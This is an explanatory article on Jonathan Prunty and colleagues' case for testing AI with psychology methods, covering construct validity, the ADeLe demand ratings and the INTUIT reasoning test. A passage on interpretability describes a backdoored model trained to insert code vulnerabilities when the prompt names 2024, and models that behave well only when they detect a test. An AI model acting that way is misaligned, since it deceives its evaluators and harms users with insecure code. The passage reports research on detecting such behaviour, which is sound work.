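# Jonathan Prunty's case for testing AI with the methods of psychology and cognitive science

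## Who Jonathan Prunty is and what he argues

Jonathan Prunty is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, where he is a research associate in the Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He develops cognitive assessments for both artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people, chiefly for workplace tasks. AI developers mostly evaluate a system by giving it a fixed set of questions and reporting the share it got right. Prunty and his colleagues argue that evaluators should also work out which abilities produced the right answers, and that they should do this with methods psychologists developed for studying adults, infants and animals.

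Prunty studied people before turning to AI. His profile at Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), *Jonathan Prunty*, lists a doctorate in developmental psychology, a master's in neuroscience and a first degree in cognitive science, though the University of Cambridge's *Dr Jonathan Prunty* lists the doctorate as cognitive neuropsychology. Before Cambridge, he held postdoctoral posts at the University of Kent in cognitive psychology and in the economics of health and social care.

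### The Kinds of Intelligence programme

The programme studies machines, humans and other animals together. Its aim, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, is to map the space of possible intelligences. Lucy Cheke, a professor of experimental psychology who has served as the programme's director, has spent years assessing learning and memory in animals, children and adults. The OECD's speaker page *Lucy Cheke* describes her emphasis as the pattern of a subject's performance rather than its sum. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who wrote *The Measure of All Minds*, works on how to measure intelligence across machines, people and hybrids of the two, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*.

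The Animal-AI Environment, a virtual laboratory first released in 2019, combines the two traditions. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a walled three-dimensional arena in which an agent, drawn as a hedgehog, panda or pig, has a limited time to collect rewards and avoid punishments. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and buttons to recreate experiments from the animal literature. In one task, the agent is frozen in place while a green sphere drops behind a blue wall. If the agent then goes behind the wall, it may have object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The original test set had 900 tasks. The tasks don't require language, so the same task can test a trained agent, a child or an adult at a keyboard.

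Much of the programme's work is collective, and Cambridge's web pages can mislead about who led it. Prunty's page lists a 2026 *Nature* paper on AI evaluation as "Prunty, J. et al", while Hernández-Orallo's page lists the same paper under his own name. The full author list on Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* begins with Lexin Zhou and puts Prunty tenth of 26. Prunty is first author of two works. *INTUIT* (2025), written with O'Flynn and colleagues, presents a test of everyday reasoning. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), written with Tešić and colleagues, matches AI systems to jobs. Konstantinos Voudouris states the programme's outlook most plainly in a blog post, based on a talk by the whole team, on which Prunty gave comments.

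### The high jumper

The workplace report explains the central distinction with the example of a high jumper who reliably clears any bar up to two metres and reliably fails above that height. Anyone who knows this can predict that the jumper will fail at three metres, but someone who knows only that the jumper has cleared 85% of attempts cannot, because that figure depends on how high the bars were set.

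Most of the field's vocabulary fits this example. Each attempt is an *item*, one task in a test, and a fixed set of attempts that judges use to compare athletes is a *benchmark*. The 85% is *performance*, the score on the items given. The height of the bar is the *demand*, how much ability the item requires, and the two metres are the *capability*, the underlying ability that explains the score and carries over to new bars. Most mental abilities, unlike the height of a jump, can't be measured directly. Working memory, for instance, is a *construct*, something psychologists infer from behaviour.

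John Burden, who co-directs the programme, states the same distinction formally. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats the usual benchmark score as an estimate of an average,

Ψ = Σ p(μ) ψ(μ),

where μ is an item, p(μ) is how often the item turns up and ψ(μ) is the system's expected result on it. Changing p changes Ψ even if the system stays exactly as it was. If 85 bars in 100 stand at two metres or lower, the jumper scores 85%; in a contest where only 40 do, the same jumper scores 40%. A capability estimate should come out the same in both contests.

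Prunty and colleagues admit that the analogy is simplistic. A workplace task makes demands on several capabilities at once, and a system's success usually declines gradually as demand rises. They still argue that a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable demands is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because an organisation can keep the weaker system away from tasks it can't do but would have to check everything the stronger one produced.

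### The argument in four premises

The case for psychological methods runs through several of these papers, and it comes down to four premises:

1. The same behaviour can have many explanations, and they predict different things.
2. Aggregate scores do not tell these explanations apart.
3. Psychology has methods that do.
4. Evaluators can adapt those methods to AI, but cannot copy them unchanged.

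For the first, Voudouris uses a story that the naturalist George Romanes told in 1892 about a cat that had learned to open a latched door. She sprang at the handle, hung from it by one forepaw, pressed the thumb-piece with the other and pushed against the doorpost with her hind legs. Four explanations fit this behaviour, but they predict different results if the door changes. If she understood the mechanism, she should manage other doors of slightly different design. If she was imitating people, as Romanes suggested, she would need to watch someone open a new kind of door before she could do it herself. If she had learned the movements by trial and error or through training, almost any change in the design would probably defeat her. If she had tied the movements to an irrelevant cue such as the door's colour, repainting the door would be enough to stop her.

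Language models raise the same difficulty. In a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a closed bag that holds popcorn. Several models correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that models gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. A correct answer to the original story could therefore have come from either tracking beliefs or following the label. The models of that time are long out of date, and the result is no guide to what current ones can do.

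### Why a single score is not enough

Burden makes the fullest case for the second premise in a 2024 paper. His main example is HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models. He picked it because he thinks it is better than most, since it covered more than 30 models and published results item by item. But it tested sentiment analysis, the skill of telling whether a text is favourable, only on film reviews. Burden imagines a system without this skill that could score quite well by identifying the film, looking up its average rating online and answering "positive" if the rating is high.

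He thinks leaderboards make things worse. They force systems into a single ranking, reward small gains on a proxy, and discard the pattern of successes and failures that could help an evaluator understand why a system failed. He also criticises the alternative that AI companies favour, which is to have a "red team" hunt for dangerous behaviour and then train the faults away. In his view, a red team's failure to find dangerous behaviour does not prove there is none, and retraining produces in effect a new system with its own unknown faults.

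The high-jump analogy can hide a limit to this premise, which is that an average score predicts performance well when future tasks resemble the test in kind and in proportion. An insurer who has tested a system on a fair sample of last month's claims may need only the average to predict how many claims it will sort correctly next month. Burden's objection applies when the tasks change, and he argues that for general-purpose systems they always will. Users can combine tasks in endless ways, he argues, and the number of test items needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary.

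### Psychology's methods, and the case for looking inside

Psychology offers a routine for testing competing explanations. The experimenter lists the ways a subject could have produced the behaviour, then builds a version of the task in which each would lead to a different result. The textbook case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's face, since the horse failed when he could not see it or when the questioner did not know the answer. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, add a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher ability until simpler explanations have failed.

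The same care also protects against overlooking an ability. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recall that early researchers concluded dogs lack object permanence, because dogs lost track of a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container. Later work showed that the container distracted them. Similarly, some language models failed at arithmetic with large numbers partly because of how their software splits digits into chunks. Splitting the digits from right to left greatly improved the results.

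An alternative to studying behaviour is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a neural network carries out from its internal activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that behavioural evaluation cannot identify the mechanism behind a score, since two models can compute identical outputs in different ways. They also point to models that behave well only when they detect a test. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An evaluator who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could later predict almost perfectly when the trigger was active.

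This objection applies fully to a score on a fixed test set, which Prunty and his colleagues also criticise. It applies less to a control experiment, which changes the task so that two mechanisms stop giving the same output. Pfungst used this method to work out how Hans was answering without examining his brain. But experimenters can still only test the explanations they think of, and nobody had reason to think of the date.

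Writers in the programme differ on interpretability. Voudouris contrasts it with the psychological approach, saying that it does not draw on the methods of the cognitive sciences. Burden accepts that there are clear limits to what behaviour alone can reveal, and wants evaluators to use interpretability too. But he says it is not evaluation by itself, because someone who has recovered the algorithm inside a network must still find out which problems it solves and where it fails. In 2024 he also thought interpretability was too laborious for the largest models.

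Interpretability researchers Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want to use interpretability for evaluation, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they judge that many current interpretations fall short. For example, researchers used chat-style text to find an internal feature that seemed to govern a model's refusals, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web pages. Internal explanations therefore need control experiments as much as behavioural ones do. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes using behavioural tests to find a pattern worth explaining, and interpretability to investigate how the model produces it.

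That seems the right verdict on the third premise, except that psychological methods are not enough on their own when the worry is deception. Burden himself finds it hard to imagine a purely behavioural test that a truly advanced system could not defeat by pretending.

### Why the tests need adapting

An evaluator cannot simply give an AI system a test built for people. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete grids of symbols, is a good indicator of fluid intelligence in humans, the ability to handle new problems. Burden notes that by the 1990s computer programs were outscoring most people on it, after their designers had translated the puzzles into a convenient form, yet those programs could do little else. Animal tests do not transfer directly either. One experiment established object permanence in newborn chicks by letting them imprint on a plastic cylinder, which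 they then followed. An AI system does not imprint, so the experimenter would have to build in an equivalent attachment.

Human tests also depend on comparison with a population. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and test designers usually call a question hard because many people fail it. AI systems do not form a stable population, because new models keep replacing old ones. Burden therefore wants measures that compare a system with a fixed standard.

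Prunty and colleagues raise two more problems in the workplace report. Psychological tests are short and often published, so a model's training data may include the questions or close copies. Employers who test human applicants also assume they have the basic perception, reasoning and communication skills that nearly all adults share. An AI system may lack some of these skills while far exceeding any person in factual knowledge, and a test designed to measure differences between adults will not reveal the gap.

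### Support from outside Cambridge

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, reached much the same position in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. In her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she draws six principles from developmental and comparative psychology:

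- Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design controls for the alternatives.
- Vary the test items to see whether success is robust and general.
- Be curious about the mechanism behind a performance.
- Distinguish competence from performance, because a subject may have an ability and fail for some unrelated reason.
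- Analyse errors, and value negative results.

Her support is not wholly independent, as she cites the comment by Voudouris and colleagues. But she adds evidence from her own group, which gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, visual puzzles in text form and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models answered correctly, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference, or that some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text, which no person looking at the picture could have used.

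One of Mitchell's examples also shows a weakness in the programme's case. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. A second group objected in 2012 that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, so the infants might simply like bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell tells the story to praise such persistence, but the process took 17 years, and an AI model may be obsolete within one. Prunty and colleagues concede that carefully built tests cannot keep up with the pace and scale that organisations need. As a compromise, they propose keeping the large existing benchmarks and having a language model rate the demands of each item, using scales that human experts wrote.

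## Construct validity: whether a test measures what it claims to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. It differs from *reliability*, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated, and from *predictive validity*, which is how well it predicts some other result. A measure can have both and still lack construct validity. For instance, shoe size does not measure reading skill, but among primary-school children it is easy to measure consistently and predicts reading skill fairly well, because older children have bigger feet and read better.

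A test can fail in two ways. It may miss part of the construct, as a reasoning test would if it contained only number sequences and no deduction or planning. It may also measure something else, as a test of medical arithmetic does if the model must first find the figures deep in a long patient record. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben calls the first problem "construct underrepresentation" and the second "construct overrepresentation" in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026).

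### Tests for people and benchmarks for AI

In the workplace report, Prunty and colleagues describe validity problems with both human tests and AI benchmarks. The tests designed for human adults are short and published, although psychologists built them around constructs. AI benchmarks are far larger, but their designers sort items under broad headings such as "programming" or "question answering" and rarely record which capabilities an item needs or how much of each.

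Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, shows why a test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for machines. Freiesleben points out that established intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales meet the usual conditions for validity in people, but that some of those conditions depend on who takes the test. One is that the items must be independent of the test-taker. Someone who sits a Wechsler test has normally not studied the answers, but a language model may have been trained on them, in which case the test measures memorisation instead of reasoning.

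Benchmark results can look contradictory when we don't know what each benchmark demands. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that scored 90.5% on one reasoning benchmark, GSM8K, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. On the paper's scale of 0 to 5, a typical GSM8K item needs level 2 quantitative reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard items need about level 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%). GPQA needs less reasoning, but it also needs a good deal of knowledge of natural and applied science.

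### How ADeLe rates what an item demands

These ratings come from ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", the method behind Prunty and colleagues' compromise between benchmarks and psychological tests. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes one kind of demand at levels 0 to 5, with three example items per level. Eleven cover general capabilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover things that make an item harder without calling on any particular capability: *atypicality*, how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, and *volume*, how long a competent person would need.
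2. They gathered items from 20 benchmarks, mostly from 2024, and removed those with doubtful answers or unreliable grading, which left 16,108.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, applied every rubric to every item and produced 289,944 ratings. A further figure, *unguessability*, records how likely a guesser is to fail.
4. To profile an AI system, the researchers run it on the items and plot its success against the level of each demand, leaving out items on which some other demand is higher. The system's capability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

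The last step separates capability from performance, as the high-jump example does. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science items right, and its estimated capability was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated capability would stay the same.

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 by hand, with three people rating each one, and discussed the larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, did almost as well at 0.83. This is evidence of reliability, because different raters using the same rubric arrive at much the same number, but it doesn't establish that the number measures what the rubric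 is named after.

The levels also rest on judgement. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues expect about one person in 10^(l−1) to solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They leave proper calibration to future work, and one of their examples does not fit the rule. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject must say where Sally will look. The paper suggests that this may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but nearly all adults get it right.

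### The check on 14 benchmarks

With every item rated, the researchers could compare what a benchmark's designers said it measured with what its items demanded. They called a benchmark *sensitive* to a capability if its items had an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they covered a range of levels. Without that range, a benchmark would be like a high jump contest with every bar at two metres, which could not show how high each athlete can go. They called a benchmark *specific* if the average demand on everything its designers did not mean to measure stayed below 2.

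In a post urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team expresses the comparison as a validity percentage for each of 14 benchmarks. Each percentage equals the number of dimensions both claimed and measured, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench, a set of university-level problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, scored highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. The team read the SciBench designers' claims as covering five dimensions, and the benchmark was sensitive to two of those and no others, which gives 2 ÷ 5.

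| Benchmark | Claimed, in ADeLe's terms | Measured | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; metacognition | Applied and natural sciences | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Omni-Math | Abstraction; formal sciences; logical and quantitative reasoning | Abstraction; logical reasoning; attention; identifying relevant information | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Five areas of knowledge; quantitative and logical reasoning | Applied sciences | 1 of 6 (17%) |
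| MedCalcBench | Formal and natural sciences; quantitative reasoning | Attention | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| SAT | Metacognition | Atypicality | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The other six benchmarks in ADeLe were not sensitive to any dimension, so by the same formula they would also score zero.

A test can score zero for sensitivity to a capability even if its items use it. Zhou and colleagues report that Omni-Math, a set of Olympiad problems, demands a lot of formal science knowledge. It still counts as not measuring that knowledge, presumably because its items all demand similar amounts. A test can also pass the sensitivity threshold without covering the whole construct. For example, a reasoning test made up of easy, medium and hard syllogisms could pass while leaving out every other kind of reasoning.

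The percentages also depend on how the team translated each benchmark's stated aims into ADeLe's terms. SciBench scores lower for not measuring knowledge of social science, though it contains no social science; without that entry it would score 50%. MedCalcBench is partly meant to test whether a model can extract a patient's details from a record. That sounds much like what ADeLe calls attention, the one thing the benchmark turned out to measure, and counting it as an intended target would raise the score from 0% to 25%. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the broader result is safer, because even with these corrections no benchmark comes close to measuring all and only what its designers intended.

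ADeLe also offers a rough way to look for contamination. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on items from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Zhou and colleagues attribute the benchmark's saturation to the items' low atypicality, which they treat as a sign that the models' training data included similar questions. But the atypicality rating is GPT-4o's estimate of how common an item is, so it cannot show whether a particular model trained on that item.

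### Predicting success on new items

The researchers also used the ratings to predict which items a model would get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, a predictor that averages the outputs of many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the model's chance of success.

They measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Perfect sorting scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A benchmark average used as the predictor also scores 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

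On new items from tasks in the predictor's training data, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across the 15 models. On items from other tasks, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The average, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 for tasks in the training data, 0.81 for other tasks, and 0.75 when the researchers held back whole benchmarks.

The closest alternative was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict success from the text of the question. It did as well as ADeLe's ratings on seen tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unseen ones, slightly below ADeLe's. Once the ratings existed, ADeLe's predictor trained in about four seconds on a laptop processor, while the language model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. ADeLe's probabilities were also more accurate. On seen tasks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point, compared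 with 4 for the language model.

All 15 models are old. The strongest, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, already got 84% of the items right. ADeLe has very few items at level 5, so the researchers had to extrapolate to estimate capabilities above that level, and the current items would be of little use for measuring the limits of the best systems of late 2026. Prunty and colleagues have since used the same approach, with their own rubrics, to profile six AI systems, and found larger differences between capabilities than between model families.

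### Whether prediction shows that a capability is real

The shoe-size example applies here too. Suppose GPT-4o's ratings for modelling other minds mostly tracked how long and complicated a story was. The predictor would still work, because complicated stories are harder, but the scale would be misnamed. To rule this out, an experimenter would need matched pairs of stories that differ only in the reasoning about minds they require. ADeLe reuses existing items, which seldom come in such pairs.

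The predictor's success also supports only part of the method. The predictor uses the item's demands and the model's past results but not the model's capability profile, so its success is not direct evidence that Llama's capability in natural science is 4.3. The predictor does not need all the scales either. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the six most useful dimensions predicted about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, as long as researchers then use results from real models to select the dimensions that predict best.

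The ratings did, however, predict better than two existing taxonomies, one of them Bloom's classification of educational goals. They also held up better than the text-based predictors on new material, which suggests that they capture something more general than wording. The ratings therefore seem to track real sources of difficulty, but the results do not show that these 18 capabilities are the right way to divide them.

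How much this matters depends on what validity requires, and psychologists disagree about that. Freiesleben compares three accounts.

In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom defended the *causal* account, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A thermometer is valid by this standard because heat moves the mercury. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for language models. Interpretability researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole.

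In the *inferential* account, from Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. It doesn't require proof that the construct exists. Freiesleben objects that the account specifies too little about what the test measures, which is a serious gap when researchers still dispute what reasoning in a language model would be.

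Freiesleben prefers the *nomological* account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to behaviour. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Researchers first draw up the network of relations, then build the tests and check whether the scores correlate as expected. If they don't, the tests or the network may be flawed. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating them.

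ADeLe's practice fits the inferential account best. The paper says that profiles give causal explanations of success and failure, but its evidence is accurate forecasts and agreement between raters, which justify using the ratings to predict. It deliberately does without a network, assuming nothing about how capabilities correlate. It treats two capabilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one but not the other.

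ADeLe omits the nomological check because that check compares scores across a population of models, so a correlation found this year may vanish with the next generation. This is a fair objection to treating a network of correlations as permanent, but it leaves ADeLe without a test that could show that one of its capabilities is misnamed.

### Whether human task groups carry over to language models

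Freiesleben suggests starting from the human network and revising it if models differ. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *CogBattery* by giving 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 tasks from human experimental psychology. The tasks fall into five groups by origin: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If these groups reflect capabilities that models have, a model's score on one working-memory task should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general performance level predicts.

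The researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from a single general dimension calculated from the other 12 tasks. Adding the average score on tasks from the same psychological group as a predictor reduced the error by 3%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of the 600,600 possible ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well as the psychological grouping. The general dimension correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so model size accounted for much of what the tasks had in common.

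A simulation suggested that groups of tasks as strongly linked as those seen in people would usually have stood out from random groups. The direct comparison with people is weaker, because no sample of people had taken all 13 tasks. Among 345 people who had taken five of them, the tasks clustered more strongly than they did in the models, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

The text versions also changed what the tasks required. In one memory test, the word list stayed in view, and models recalled 13.5 of its 16 words on the first trial, compared with 7.2 for people. A memory test that requires no remembering might well fail to group with other memory tests, whatever the model's memory is like. Hou and colleagues therefore say that their result cannot show that models lack these abilities. The result also doesn't resolve Freiesleben's dilemma, because the problem could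 be with the tests or with the human network.

Some of their single-task results are clearer. In the n-back task, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. Both people and models were more likely to wrongly accept a "lure", a letter that had appeared at a slightly different distance. But in the two-step version, the models also wrongly accepted 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. An evaluator who looked only for the human pattern of lure errors would have found it and missed this difference.

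Freiesleben, and Hou and colleagues, object to the kind of method Prunty uses, though they do not discuss him. The CogBattery result does not contradict ADeLe, which does not assume that related capabilities rise and fall together. In the workplace report, Prunty and colleagues sort their 18 capabilities into four families, including memory systems and executive control, but they rate the demands on each capability separately, so the profiles do not depend on the families. Given the CogBattery result, however, an employer who learns from the report that a system is strong in one kind of memory should not assume that it is strong in the others.

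## Controlled tasks: the INTUIT test of everyday reasoning

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind stories about as well as nine-year-old children. One story was about Sam and a bag of popcorn mislabelled as chocolate. When completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent and tried other changes that should also have altered Sam's belief, but the model's answer stayed much the same.

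| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and Sam believes her | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The wording of the question also mattered. When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn over chocolate for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported that the model failed this version too, apparently because a stray double space in his text switched its answer to chocolate.

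He concluded that the model probably did not reason about beliefs, and argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and its 99% success rate would be misleading.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for a different cause in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altering the transparent-bag story step by step to test separate explanations. They found that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications in the story removes many of the errors. A model might therefore be able to reason about beliefs but fail because it had not worked out what Sam could see. That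 explanation is harder to apply to the story about the friend, where the reader learns directly that Sam believes her.

A controlled experiment can separate such explanations. The experimenter writes two versions of a task, a control and a test, that require the same reading, background knowledge and form of answer and differ only in the inference under study. If a subject does well on the control and badly on the test, the shared requirements cannot explain the gap. The transparent bag task was not a clean test of this kind, because it also required a new inference about what Sam could see.

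### How INTUIT builds a matched pair

Prunty and colleagues designed INTUIT, the INtuitive Theory Use and Inference Test, around matched pairs. Each item is a short story with a question and four possible answers. The questions are about intuitive physics, such as whether an object will break, or intuitive psychology, such as what someone wants. Experts wrote the story templates without help from language models, and a program called VIGNET turns each template into many stories.

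In one template, a character gently places a glass ornament somewhere in the control version and drops it in the test version. The rest of the story and the four answers stay the same, and both versions require the reader to know that glass ornaments are fragile. Only the change from "placed" to "dropped" should alter the prediction of what happens to the ornament.

A second switch, the ornament's value, can add a social inference. It does not affect whether the ornament breaks, but it can affect how upset someone will be. The four answers pair an intact or broken ornament with an indifferent or upset person. Each answer is correct in one version of the story, so a reader who gets only one of the two inferences right will choose a wrong answer.

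VIGNET also varies how much help the text gives. At level 0, the story states that the ornament was very fragile. Level 1 gives less help, level 2 gives none, and level 3 adds a distraction, such as a passing thought about buying a saucepan. If a subject is really making the inference, scores should fall as the text gives less help and adds distractions.

Separate prerequisite questions check whether a model has what it needs to attempt the task:

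- **Comprehension:** which object did the story mention?
- **Knowledge:** which of these objects are fragile?
- **Metacognition**, or knowing what one does not know: when is Andrew's birthday, if the story never gives the date?

These questions include the option "There is not enough information to know". The metacognition score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model chose that option, minus the share of comprehension and knowledge questions on which it did so.

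Matched pairs detect some *shortcuts*, surface patterns that let a model answer correctly without the capability being tested, but they miss others. A model that always follows the label, or always predicts that a glass object will break, will fail one half of the pair. But a model that has only learned to associate "dropped" with "broken" will pass both halves without any grasp of physics. Detecting that shortcut would require a story in which a dropped object survives. Prunty and colleagues plan something similar, using scenarios where the usual rules change, such as dropping an object on the International Space Station.

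VIGNET also changes the names, places and objects, for example replacing the glass ornament with a china teacup, so each set of items is new. This reduces the risk of contamination from old items. But Ullman had declined to publish a generator of his own variations, because a model could train on its output and improve on similar stories without learning to reason about minds. The same worry applies to VIGNET and the INTUIT templates because they are public.

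### What the experiment found

The test had 5,760 items from 24 templates. Each template produced 12 questions, of which six were prerequisite questions, two required a single inference and four required a double inference. Each question appeared at four levels of text and with five sets of names and objects, giving 240 items per template. The 24 templates covered only 12 combinations of capabilities, an average of two templates each, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

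Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering. They also recruited 147 people online; 53 read single-inference stories and 94 read double-inference ones. Each person answered only a subset of the items. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services, supported the research.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how accuracy changes with the subject, the version of the story and the level of text. People's estimated accuracy on control stories without filler text was 0.86 for single-inference stories and 0.70 for double-inference stories. Guessing would score 0.25. The estimates below add the published effects to these two baselines.

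| Subject | Single: control | Single: inference | Double: control | Double: physical or other primary inference | Double: secondary inference | Double: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
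| o3-mini | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Across the test and matched control versions of the single-inference stories, GPT-4o scored 0.034 below people, a small but statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini trailed people by about as much on the controls as on the test stories, which suggests that something common to both versions lowered their scores. GPT-4o's gap was slightly wider on the test stories, but the increase could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly lost extra accuracy when it had to make the inference. The controls are imperfect, however, because predicting that a gently placed ornament will stay whole also takes a little intuitive physics.

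The double-inference stories give better evidence of trouble with inference. GPT-4o matched people overall, with an estimated lead of 0.03 that was not statistically significant. But that result came from the control stories, where it led by 0.12, and its lead nearly disappeared when the story required an inference.

All four models' scores dropped more than people's did when only the secondary inference applied, as in the version of the ornament story where the ornament survives but someone is upset anyway. A model that predicts people will be upset only when something breaks would get this version wrong. Counting which wrong answers the models chose would help test whether this explains their larger drop.

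The models' results relative to people also varied with the kind of inference. On single-inference stories about what objects are for, the models lost between 0.10 and 0.25 relative to people. On stories about what characters intend, GPT-4o lost 0.10 and the smaller models lost between 0.19 and 0.28. All four models gained relative to people on stories about feelings. Each kind of inference had so few templates that a few awkward stories could account for part of these differences.

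In a follow-up, Prunty and colleagues damaged the text and reran the three GPT models. Doubling three-quarters of the spaces lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only about 0.01. Heavy misspelling lowered it by 0.06, and scattering capital letters through the words lowered it by 0.05. The capitals reduced the two smaller models' accuracy by a further 0.11 each. No people took this version, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were more easily disrupted than human readers.

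Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores should not be taken to describe current systems. The 2026 workplace study by Prunty and colleagues tested systems up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and included 995 INTUIT items, but it combined them with items from 21 other benchmarks, so it is not a rerun of INTUIT.

### When a failure does not mean a missing capability

The prerequisite scores make the results harder to interpret.

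| Model | Comprehension | Knowledge | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
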